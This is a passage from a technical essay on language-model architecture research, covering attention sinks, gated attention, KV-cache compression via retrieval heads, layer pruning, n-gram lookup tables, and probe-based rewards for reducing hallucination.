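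Setting *s* to 0 gives Miller's version. With *s* = 5 and four tokens that all score 0, each token gets 0.7%, and the remaining 97.4% is assigned to no token. The larger model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so the change adds 2,304 parameters, one per head, to a model with 117 billion.

Half the layers in gpt-oss attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. In those layers the first token of a long text soon falls outside that range, as it does in window attention, so a sink term that doesn't depend on any token seems particularly useful there. OpenAI doesn't give this as its reason, though. The model card shows that the idea reached production, but OpenAI published no comparison with and without the term, so the card can't be used to determine how much the models gained from it.

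Fu, Zeng and colleagues show that the term amounts to a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales a head's output. Call the sum of the exponentials over the real tokens *Z*. The share of attention that reaches real tokens is then

$$\frac{Z}{Z + e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s - \ln Z}} = \sigma(\ln Z - s)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The head computes an ordinary weighted average over the real tokens and multiplies it by this share. A first token with a near-zero value has the same effect in an ordinary transformer. In the table of weights above, the gate stands at 2% when nothing is relevant and at 88% when the second token is.

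### The Qwen team's search for the best gate

Alibaba's Qwen team built such a gate explicitly, though the team started from a different problem. Gates have been common in neural networks since the LSTM of 1997, and several recent attention designs included them, but nobody had isolated what the gates themselves contributed. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the team compared over 30 variants, using mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion weights (about 2.5 billion active for each token) and dense models with 1.7 billion.

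The basic operation multiplies some intermediate result *Y* by a gate computed from the current token's vector *X*:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W)$$

The variants differed in where the gate sits, whether it scales a whole head or each entry separately, whether heads share it, whether it multiplies or adds, and which function replaces σ. To check that any gain didn't simply come from a bigger model, the team also spent extra weights in more conventional ways. These are the main results for the mixture-of-experts models after 400 billion tokens, where MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

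| Change to the model | Added weights (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| More key-value heads | 50 | 5.979 | 59.78 |
| More query heads | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84 |
| Gate on each entry of the attention output | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate per head on the attention output | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate on the values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
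| Gate after the layer's final matrix | 100 | 6.017 | 59.41 |

The added weights don't explain the gain. The best gate beat a control with the same number of added weights and another with twice as many, and a gate with only 1.6 million weights did almost as well as the best one. Gating slowed the model by less than 2%.

The gate also helped dense models trained at a larger scale, but by much less. The team narrowed the MLPs to offset the gate's added parameters, so both versions were the same size. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with the gate and 6.180 without it, and the MMLU score was 59.61 with the gate, compared with 59.10.

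Gating also made training more stable. In a deeper model trained on a trillion tokens, the ungated version diverged at a high learning rate, while the gated one trained normally and reached a slightly lower perplexity than it did at the usual rate. For a lab that trains very large models, stability may be worth more than a small gain in perplexity, because a failed run can waste a lot of money.

The team looked at attention sinks only after establishing these gains. The plain model sent an average of 46.7% of its attention to the first token across layers, and 83% in one layer. The best gate cut the average to 4.8%, and the largest activations fell from about 1,053 to 94. A head that can scale its own output down to zero no longer needs to attend to the first token to do so.

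The long-context results look like the strongest evidence that losing the sink is useful. The team first trained the models to handle 32,000 tokens, then stretched them to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that rescales the position encoding. These are their scores on RULER, a test of retrieval and reasoning over long texts:

| Text length | Plain model | Gated model |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens, before stretching | 79.50 | 79.77 |
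| 32,000 tokens, after stretching | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 tokens, after stretching | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 tokens, after stretching | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Qiu, Wang and colleagues summarise this as a gain of over 10 points, though it is 27 to 29 at the two longest lengths. The models were level before stretching, so they infer that sinks may do no harm within the length a model was trained for. They suggest that a plain model's sinks fail to adapt when YaRN changes the positions, while a gate depends on the content of the current token and so is less affected. This is plausible, but they tested only the plain model and the best gate. Testing a stretched model with a weaker gate and its sink intact would have shown whether the sink was to blame.

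### From experiments to Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek

In September 2025, Alibaba added the gate to the full-attention layers of Qwen3-Next, which also has linear-attention layers. Fu, Zeng and colleagues also list the gate in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use full attention, and that these layers are gated. DeepSeek-V4 instead uses a learned sink term like the one in gpt-oss.

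The Qwen team later examined several of these models in Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. In an earlier Qwen model without the gate, some activations exceeded 1,000, whereas the largest in Qwen3-Next was 38.5. Qwen3-Next still had sinks, but they were weaker. In gpt-oss, the learned term had completely replaced real tokens as the sink. But Fu, Zeng and colleagues report that in DeepSeek-V4, the first token can attract a lot of attention despite the learned term.

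Smaller activations also make models easier to quantize, which companies do to save memory by storing a model's numbers at low precision. A few huge values stretch the scale, so ordinary values lose detail. A company might therefore want to remove sinks even if doing so didn't improve the model's predictions.

### Does removing the sink improve predictions?

The gate removed the sink and lowered perplexity, so it is tempting to conclude that the sink had been holding the model back. The Qwen team's own variants already cast doubt on this. Qiu, Wang and colleagues measured the first token's share of attention for several weaker gates:

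| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the attention output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| On the attention output, same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the attention output, shared between heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the attention output, separate for each entry | 4.8% | 5.761 |

A gate that can't fall below 0.5 achieves nearly half of the improvement while leaving the sink almost unchanged. The shared gate achieves 85% of the improvement with 30% of attention still on the first token. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than removing the sink.

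The team thinks the gate helps by adding non-linearity. In ordinary attention, only a weighted average separates the matrix that produces the values from the matrix at the end of the layer, so the two are mathematically equivalent to a single, more limited matrix. A gate between them prevents this. Two other results are consistent with this explanation. A gate placed after the final matrix had almost no effect, while normalising each head's output, which adds hardly any weights, lowered perplexity to 5.847.

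Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the question most directly. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each and changed one setting at a time. Their sink ratio measures how prevalent sinks are across the model:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate on each entry, computed from the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
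| One gate per head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate computed only from the token's identity | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Extra normalisation, applied to queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a fixed function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The sink ratio in the table ranges from 4.5% to 61%, but perplexity barely changes. Perplexity is 10.0 with a gate that removes the sink, with a gate that leaves two thirds of it in place, and with a change that strengthens it. Two of the changes nearly eliminate massive activations while the sink remains, so the two phenomena are separable. Sun and colleagues conclude that designers can suppress either one without hurting the model's predictions.

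As the last row shows, the models formed far fewer sinks when the training loss ignored the early part of each text. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that sinks mainly help a head concentrate on nearby words when distant ones aren't useful.

In ordinary training, better models tend to have stronger sinks. Doubling the training data lowered perplexity to 9.5 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%, while too low a learning rate produced a worse model with a weaker sink. Someone who compared only ordinary models might conclude that sinks improve them.

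Several other teams have compared models with and without a gate, and their results suggest that the Qwen team's best-known figure is unusually large. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, so one can put the results on roughly the same scale:

| Study | Model | Training tokens | Fall in loss from the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu, Wang and colleagues | 15B mixture of experts | 400 billion | 0.045 |
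| Qiu, Wang and colleagues | 1.7B dense, 48 layers | 1 trillion | 0.036 |
| Qiu, Wang and colleagues | 1.7B dense, 28 layers | 400 billion | 0.013 |
| Qiu, Wang and colleagues | 1.7B dense, 28 layers | 3.5 trillion | 0.008 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7B dense | 100 billion | about 0.01 |
| Qiu, Huang and colleagues | 2B dense | 120 billion | 0.007 |

Part of the 0.045 gain comes from the added weights. Compared with the control that has the same number of added weights, the gain is 0.033. Fu, Zeng and colleagues also found small and uneven effects in models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion weights. The gate slightly worsened prediction in the smallest model and slightly improved it in the other two. In the largest, the average score over ten benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 46.3, but the MMLU score fell by almost a point. Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gate's effect on sinks, but their models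 had only about a million weights, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

These results suggest that the gate improves ordinary prediction, though mostly by a small amount, and that little of the improvement comes from removing the sink. There is a stronger case for removing sinks when the goal is to extend the context, stabilize training or use low precision.

### What happens when the sink has no replacement

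Sinks may still be useful to the model. Qiu, Huang and colleagues capped activations while training an ungated model. With a cap of 100 or less, training diverged. With a cap of 1,000, it finished, but the loss was 0.006 higher than without a cap. When the model had a gate, training finished even with a cap of 10, which raised the loss by 0.003. They argue that the huge activations let the model scale its other signals up and down. Without them, the model needs another way to do this, which the gate provides.

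*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a softmax transformer must form a sink for some tasks. This is consistent with the experiments above, in which most of the models that lost their sinks had gained a gate.

Ablation alone can lead an interpretability researcher to overestimate how much an attention sink matters to someone designing a model. Deleting the first token from a finished Llama 2 model destroys its ability to predict text, which shows that the finished model depends on its sink. But a similar model trained with a gate from the start performs just as well with hardly any sink, so a model doesn't have to depend on one.

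*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that the first token can be vital to a model as a whole even when some of the heads that attend to it are expendable. Ablating one part at a time can therefore miss what the parts do together.

### Who or what deserves the credit

In StreamingLLM, the diagnosis led to the fix. Xiao and colleagues located the failure, looked inside the model, used line breaks to rule out the competing explanation, and then kept exactly the tokens they had concluded the model needed. This is a better example than H3 of a finding that came first and that the designers then used. But the gain isn't a capability externality, because the team was trying to run long conversations cheaply, not doing safety research. It shows that understanding a mechanism can quickly help people who want to cut costs.

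It's less clear that the saving would otherwise have taken long to arrive. Perplexity jumps when the first token leaves the cache, and an engineer who noticed this might well have tried keeping that token without knowing anything about softmax. Other researchers were also close. In 2023, Miller published the modified softmax, another team found that some tokens in image models act as stores for spare attention, and Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort proposed ways of "helping attention heads do nothing" in a paper on quantization. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had seen induction heads attend to the first token by default as early as 2021, but Xiao and colleagues cite the quantization work rather than Anthropic's when they introduce the idea.

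Qiu, Wang and colleagues found the gate by comparing designs, and the sink analysis then helped explain what it did. That explanation was incomplete. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, call it "largely phenomenological" and offer a more detailed one. During training, every later token that attends to the first one adds a correction to it, and these corrections accumulate. In a model with 410 million weights, the first token's values received corrections 25 times as large as the average for other tokens, and the gate reduced this to about 6 times. This may partly explain why gated models train more smoothly, but Kim and colleagues published their explanation more than a year after Alibaba shipped the gate.

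The wider field followed a similar order. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, reviewed more than 200 studies and found that researchers mostly exploited sinks from 2023, turned to explaining them from 2024, and began removing them systematically in 2025. These phases overlap, and much of the explaining came after the first practical uses.

Interpretability may still have helped lead to the gate. Bondarenko and colleagues had already used one in 2023, in smaller language models and image models, because they understood that attention heads sometimes need to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues describe that work as the most closely related to their own. They don't say it gave them the idea, and gates were familiar enough that a broad search would probably have included this one anyway.

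Explanations can also lead to new improvements. After Fu, Zeng and colleagues understood the sink as a gate, they noticed that most of each layer's contribution comes from a few heads. This imbalance is a familiar problem in mixture-of-experts models, so they borrowed the usual remedy, an extra training penalty for uneven use. In their plain model with 2 billion weights, the penalty raised the benchmark average from 45.5 to 46.8, more than adding a gate did, and the sink remained. The explanation clearly came before the design, although the result so far covers only fairly small models and some fine-tuning of models with up to 8 billion weights.

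A controlled comparison can show how much a gate lowers perplexity in a given model, but not whether the designers got the gate from a theory of attention sinks, a paper on quantization or a list of 30 things to try. Dividing the credit requires records of what the designers knew and what they would have tried next. For gpt-oss, OpenAI has published only a sentence that describes its term as "similar to" two earlier ideas.

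## Experiments that use knowledge of a model's parts to cut its cost

Many attention heads attend mainly to the first token and the most recent ones. The KV cache still stores every key and value for these heads, even in a text of a million tokens. A developer who knew which heads use the middle of a text could shrink the cache for all the others.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for these heads with a test called needle in a haystack. They hid a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that only this sentence answers. As the model wrote each token of its answer, they checked which input token each head attended to most. If that token lay in the needle and matched the one being written, they counted it as copied by the head. A head's retrieval score is the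 share of the needle it copies:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g* is the set that head *h* copied. A head that copies nine of the needle's ten tokens scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model on models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. Only 3% to 6% of attention heads had a retrieval score above 0.1, and about half or more scored zero. When they ablated the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's accuracy on the needle test fell below 50%. Ablating random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluent sentences but made up the answer.

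The heads also matter for reasoning. In Mistral 7B, ablating them hardly affected answers the model gave directly, but it worsened answers the model worked out step by step, probably because working step by step requires the model to keep referring back to the question.

The search for retrieval heads drew partly on work on induction heads, which also copy from earlier text. Wu and colleagues recommended taking retrieval heads into account when compressing the KV cache. They argued that StreamingLLM loses facts because it keeps these heads from attending to the middle of the text.

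### DuoAttention

Six months later, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) applied this advice in *DuoAttention*. Guangxuan Xiao had also led the work on StreamingLLM and co-written the paper on retrieval heads.

DuoAttention keeps the full cache for retrieval heads. All other heads keep only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. To sort the heads, the researchers gave each key-value head a gate *α* between 0 and 1 that mixes the two kinds of attention:

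$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{streaming}$$

All gates start at 1. Training leaves the model's own weights alone and adjusts only the gates, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + 0.05 \sum |\alpha|$$

The first term measures how much the model's final vectors differ from those of the unmodified model. The second pushes every gate towards zero, so a gate stays high only if removing its head's access to the middle of the text makes the output worse. The training texts contain ten random passkeys of 32 words each, which the model must repeat at the end. Ordinary text would give too weak a signal, since a model can predict most words from the ones nearby. After 2,000 steps, the heads with the highest gates keep their full cache.

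Xiao and colleagues kept 25% of the heads in Llama 2 7B and 50% in Llama 3 8B. The saving for Llama 3 8B is easy to work out. It has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, or 256 in total. Each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, which comes to 512 bytes. For a text of 1,048,576 tokens:

| | Heads | Tokens stored per head | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cache | 256 | 1,048,576 | 137.4 GB |
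| DuoAttention, retrieval heads | 128 | 1,048,576 | 68.7 GB |
| DuoAttention, other heads | 128 | 320 | 0.02 GB |

The cache shrinks by half, but the model's weights still take about 16 GB, so the total doesn't quite fit on an 80 GB graphics processor. Xiao and colleagues found that total memory fell by a factor of up to 1.67 for this model and up to 2.55 for Llama 2 7B. They fitted 3.3 million tokens on one processor by also storing the weights and the cache at lower precision.

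Llama 3 70B lost little quality with half the cache. Its MMLU score fell from 79.38% to 79.35%, and its score on a programming test fell from 47.9% to 47.1%. StreamingLLM scored 5.6% on the programming test with the same amount of cache.

Two other compression methods, FastGen and RazorAttention, choose heads by their attention patterns. When Xiao and colleagues tried this on Mistral 7B, the model recalled passkeys much less reliably than it did with the trained gates. One reason is that attention weights show where a head attends but not how much the result matters. A head can attend strongly to a token whose value is close to zero, as happens with attention sinks. Wu and colleagues also classed a smaller share of heads as retrieval heads (about 5%) than DuoAttention keeps in Llama 2 7B (about 25%). Interpretability contributed the idea that heads divide into two kinds, but measuring the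 damage directly was a better way to tell them apart.

This is the second of Hobbhahn and Chan's three routes, in which a finding motivates a design. The finding probably made little difference, because FastGen already gave different heads different caches in 2023, before anyone had described retrieval heads.

The DuoAttention paper reports tests on open models, not commercial use. Large models from 2025 such as gpt-oss, Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next are divided in a similar way, but by whole layers, with full attention in only some of them. Their developers chose this design before training, so they saved memory without having to find any retrieval heads. Research on the heads still continues, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) tries to make models better at long texts by optimising the retrieval heads themselves.

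### Removing whole layers

Since each layer adds something to the residual stream, a layer that adds very little should be easy to remove. Interpretability researchers had seen signs that some layers do add little. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, shows how the prediction changes from layer to layer by converting the vector after an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities, as if it had come from the last layer. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) cite such studies as strong support for their approach to removing layers.

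To decide which *n* layers to remove, they compared the vector *x* that enters a block of layers with the one that leaves it, at the last token of a text:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x^{(\ell+n)}\|}\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Gromov and colleagues removed the block with the smallest average distance, joined the layers on either side of it, and repaired the model with a little fine-tuning, which they call healing.

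MMLU scores stayed nearly flat as researchers removed more layers, then suddenly fell to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% in early Qwen models. So Llama 2 70B could lose more than 30 of its 80 layers and still answer MMLU questions about as well as before.

Testing only on MMLU would have badly underestimated the damage. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, began to fall as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers, and the model's loss on ordinary text rose steadily. Letting the model reason step by step on MMLU didn't make its score collapse any earlier, so longer answers alone don't explain the damage. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge.

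Gromov and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which removes the deepest layers except for the very last one. It requires no measurements inside the model and no need to run the full model first. It did very badly without healing, but with healing it nearly matched the similarity method, and its question-answering scores may even have held up under slightly deeper cuts. A little fine-tuning therefore made most of the measurement unnecessary. But the idea for the simpler method still came from the analysis, which had shown that neighbouring deep layers had similar outputs.

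This is an example of the first route, because the same study examined the model's internals and produced the saving. Pruned models have reached users, but not necessarily by this method. NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, released in 2025, is a smaller version of Llama 3.3 70B in which some layers have no attention part. NVIDIA used an automated search over many alternatives to choose what to cut, rather than looking for similar layers.

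*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, also describes a cut that looked harmless in the first evaluation but turned out to lower quality in later tests. The new architecture splits the residual stream into four parallel branches. In trained models, two branches usually dominated, so the team tried using only the two strongest at each step. Loss and benchmark scores barely changed after the first stage of training, but quality clearly dropped after the later stages, and the team abandoned the idea.

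The same report also tries to fix underused depth by helping layers pass information on instead of removing them. With a single residual stream, an early layer's output competes with everything later layers add. In models with 25 billion weights, the four-branch design lowered the loss from 1.617 to 1.590 and raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 50.9 to 54.7. After measuring these gains, the team traced what each layer read and found that one branch was carrying the first layer's output across ten or more layers, which explained the improvement.

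### Engram: a lookup table for common phrases

A third way to save computation is to have the model look up things it would otherwise work out. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), at DeepSeek and Peking University, use an example from earlier research by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who translated a model's intermediate vectors into words as it read "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model took six layers to recognise this fixed phrase. At the word "Wales", the first two layers represented only a country in the United Kingdom, layer 4 represented a royal title, and Diana herself did not appear until layer 6.

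DeepSeek's module, Engram, looks up such phrases in a table:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens at each position, and treats variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same.
2. A hash function turns each short sequence into row numbers. There are eight tables for each length, so two phrases that happen to share a row in one table rarely share rows in all of them.
3. Engram joins the 16 rows it finds into one memory vector *e*.
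4. A gate compares *e* with the current vector *h* in the residual stream. If the two don't fit together, the gate stays almost closed.
5. Engram adds the gated result to the residual stream.

The gate is

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)\cdot \text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

and the module adds *α* times *W_V e*, after passing it through a short convolution. A lookup takes the same amount of computation however large the table is. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can also fetch the rows in advance from a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than memory on a graphics processor.

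Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion were active for each token. Both trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One of them had 55 experts instead of 72 and used the weights this freed for a table of 5.7 billion:

| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
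| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Several needles in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

Oddly, a table of phrases helped with reasoning more than with trivia. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is because the lookup frees the early layers for other work, which in effect makes the network deeper. They support this with two interpretability tools. Using the logit lens, they found that the Engram model's early layers were closer to its final prediction than the comparison model's were to its own. A measure of similarity between layers matched layer 5 of the Engram model with roughly layer 12 of the comparison model.

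They also tried the table at different layers of a smaller, 12-layer model. The loss was 1.808 without a table and 1.770 with one at layer 2. The benefit shrank as they moved the table deeper, as expected if their explanation is right.

### N-gram tables in Qwen and other models

The Qwen team repeated this placement test with different results. A sequence of *n* tokens is called an n-gram, and the architecture report calls the table an n-gram embedding. The table was the same size in every position:

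| Position of the table | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 45.4 |
| Layer 2 | 1.541 | 47.9 |
| Layer 10 | 1.544 | 46.6 |
| Layer 15 | 1.543 | 47.4 |
| Layer 25 | 1.541 | 47.4 |

The table lowered the loss as much at layer 25 as it did early in the model. If it helped mainly by reducing the work of the early layers, it should have helped much less at layer 25, after those layers had already run. This result makes DeepSeek's explanation look incomplete but doesn't refute it, because the two teams used different models and amounts of training. The Qwen team chose layer 2 because the software can fetch the table's rows while the first layer is running.

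The two teams also disagree about how much the table helps. When the Qwen team removed experts to make room for it, as DeepSeek had done, the loss fell slightly, from 1.202 to 1.197 at best, but benchmark scores did not clearly improve. The table gave broad gains only when the team added it without removing experts. Making the table ten times larger lowered the loss from 1.553 to 1.526, but the score on school maths problems fell from 65.1 to 63.0.

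Even so, n-gram tables reached released models within months. Qwen's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion weights in the main model and 51 billion in the table. LMSYS's post *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* reports that moving the table to ordinary memory reduced the space taken up by weights on each of four graphics processors from 83.9 to 60.5 GiB. This left room to cache 3.28 million tokens instead of 1.84 million, at practically the same speed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram in layers 2 and 15, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026). *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite, which uses 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion weights for n-grams.

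The tables don't help every model. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models that learned to keep the gates on their n-gram tables almost closed, so that removing the tables did almost no harm. According to the report, this happened because the models' first layers already combined neighbouring tokens through short convolutions and because too many phrases shared the same rows. The second reason may matter more, since most of Qwen's layers also contain short convolutions and its much larger table still helped. The Metis developers still plan a table of 50 billion weights for the next version.

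Interpretability influenced Engram's rationale more than its design. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier findings about how models recognise names, which would make this the second route, but they chose the table's size and position by training models and comparing losses. They used the logit lens only to explain the result. The Qwen team justifies its table on the grounds that it uses few resources, and doesn't cite any analysis of a model's internals. N-Grammer had already added n-gram tables to a transformer in 2022, and Meituan published its design in the same month as DeepSeek. The tables would probably have reached production at about the same time without the research on how models recognise names.

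## Experiments that use interpretability tools inside training

In the cases so far, researchers learned something about how models work, and engineers then changed a design. Developers can also use interpretability tools during training, measuring what is happening inside a model and using the measurement to decide what the model learns next. Hobbhahn and Chan meant this kind of gain when they listed better tools as a way to make models more capable.

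Researchers can use an interpretability measurement as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Code is easy to score by running it, but checking every fact in a biography takes a lot of time and work. A probe, a small classifier that detects a property from the model's activations, could provide a score with little work.

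A developer can also use a model's internals to choose or repair training data. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes the data and methods behind its models, reported on work by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire predicted how training on pairs of better and worse answers would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader capability gains. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, applies sparse autoencoders to classifying toxic text, writing new safety examples, fine-tuning models not to switch languages unexpectedly, and reinforcement learning.

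Goodfire's best-documented experiment uses probes as a reward. It is also working on a more ambitious idea, choosing which parts of each training update to apply.

### How the hallucination experiment worked

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. Earlier research had found that a model's activations often carry information about whether a claim is true, even when the model gets the claim wrong. In a shorter account of the experiment with the same title, the company Goodfire suggests that a model might not use this information because earlier training rewarded fluent, confident answers, or because the part of the network that checks facts is poorly connected to the part that writes.

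The experiment went as follows:

1. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It judged 65% of them supported and 23% unsupported, and couldn't settle the rest.
2. The team trained two probes on these labels. One finds claims in Gemma's text, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is false.
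3. When that probability reaches 0.7, Gemma gets the claim back and has to maintain, correct or retract it. The probes steer the model in this sense: they decide where it must reconsider.
4. Two more probes score the response. One estimates whether a correction is right and the other whether a retraction withdraws the actual error. Both learned from Gemini's verdicts on earlier attempts.
5. Gemma writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The team repeated this for 360 training steps.

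There was plenty of room for improvement. When the original Gemma tried to correct a false claim, it succeeded only 15% of the time.

The reward also had to discourage vague or unreadable responses, so the original Gemma served as a judge of style:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable or badly formatted | −0.2 |
| Vague, or maintains the claim | 0 |
| Specific correction | Probability from the correction probe, between 0.1 and 0.95 |
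| Specific retraction | Probability from the retraction probe, adjusted and multiplied by 0.65 |

Retractions receive a lower reward because they are easier. Without the lower reward and a further adjustment that kept corrections near 60% of the mix, Gemma might have learned to retract everything.

During training, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text, never on the new model's own activations. They did this so that the new model would learn to write more accurate text rather than to produce activations that score well on the probes.

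### What the 58% consists of

The team tested the system on 999 new questions, and Gemini again counted the false claims. Averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Version | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained Gemma on its own | 15.8 |
| Trained Gemma, with its corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, counting the claims it corrected or retracted | 7.4 |

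To get the last figure, the team added 0.9 true claims per answer that the model wrongly took back and subtracted 3.1 false claims that it dealt with properly. The reduction is therefore

$$1 - \frac{9.6 + 0.9 - 3.1}{17.5} \approx 0.58$$

The 58% reduction in false claims is for the model and its probes together. Without the probes, the trained model made only 10% fewer false claims. Inserting corrections into the text while the model is still generating it accounts for the largest part of the reduction, 35 percentage points. Goodfire thinks these corrections keep the model from building on its own errors and may also make it more careful.

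Much of that benefit doesn't require training. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original Gemma made 31% fewer false claims. Training raised the reduction to about 57%, and using the probes to choose from 32 responses each time added roughly one more percentage point.

The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it didn't improve by saying less. On standard benchmarks, its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2 and the other nine scores moved by a point or less, so Goodfire's report of no degradation is nearly right.

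A more serious side effect was that the trained model almost never stood by a true claim when the probes wrongly flagged it, whereas the original Gemma did so 29% to 44% of the time. This is unsurprising, because standing by a claim earned no reward. In about 3% of answers, the inserted text disrupted the model's answer. When asked about a real court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected one detail, later said it had never heard of the case, and then kept retracting its own statements.

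The grading is also not fully independent, because Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the results. Any systematic mistake it made in both roles would count as success. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand to guard against this.

### Did it help to read the internals?

Prasad and colleagues compared their probes with having Gemma grade its own responses in words. When each method was used to choose from 256 responses, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained on Gemma's written grades hallucinated more than before.

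They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the data used to train the reward probes. Combined with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections, this reduced false claims by 39%, but the fine-tuned model was no more accurate without them. They evaluated only one such run.

Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The $3,800 doesn't include the 5 million labels, which a developer has to pay for before the probes can be built.

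Using a probe as a reward is similar to using a reward model, which developers have long done. A reward model is a language model with a small readout on the last layer, trained to predict human preferences. Goodfire's probes use activations from earlier layers and were trained on fact-checks. Comparing them with a conventional reward model trained on the same labels would show how much of the gain comes from using earlier layers.

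### Intentional design

Goodfire sees the experiment as the start of a larger programme, which its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, described in the February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data or the rewards, and train again. McGrath wants them to see what each example would teach the model and to choose what it learns.

The essay's example is a text that solves arithmetic problems in pirate-speak. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic, but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire takes the gradient *g*, which gives the direction in which the example pushes the residual stream at each token, and compares it with the direction *f* of each feature in a sparse autoencoder:

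$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(f \cdot g_t)$$

Here *a* is how active the feature is at token *t*, and *T* is the number of tokens. A score far from zero means the example would change the model's use of that feature a lot. In the pirate text, the high-scoring features include arithmetic and pirate-speak, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So".

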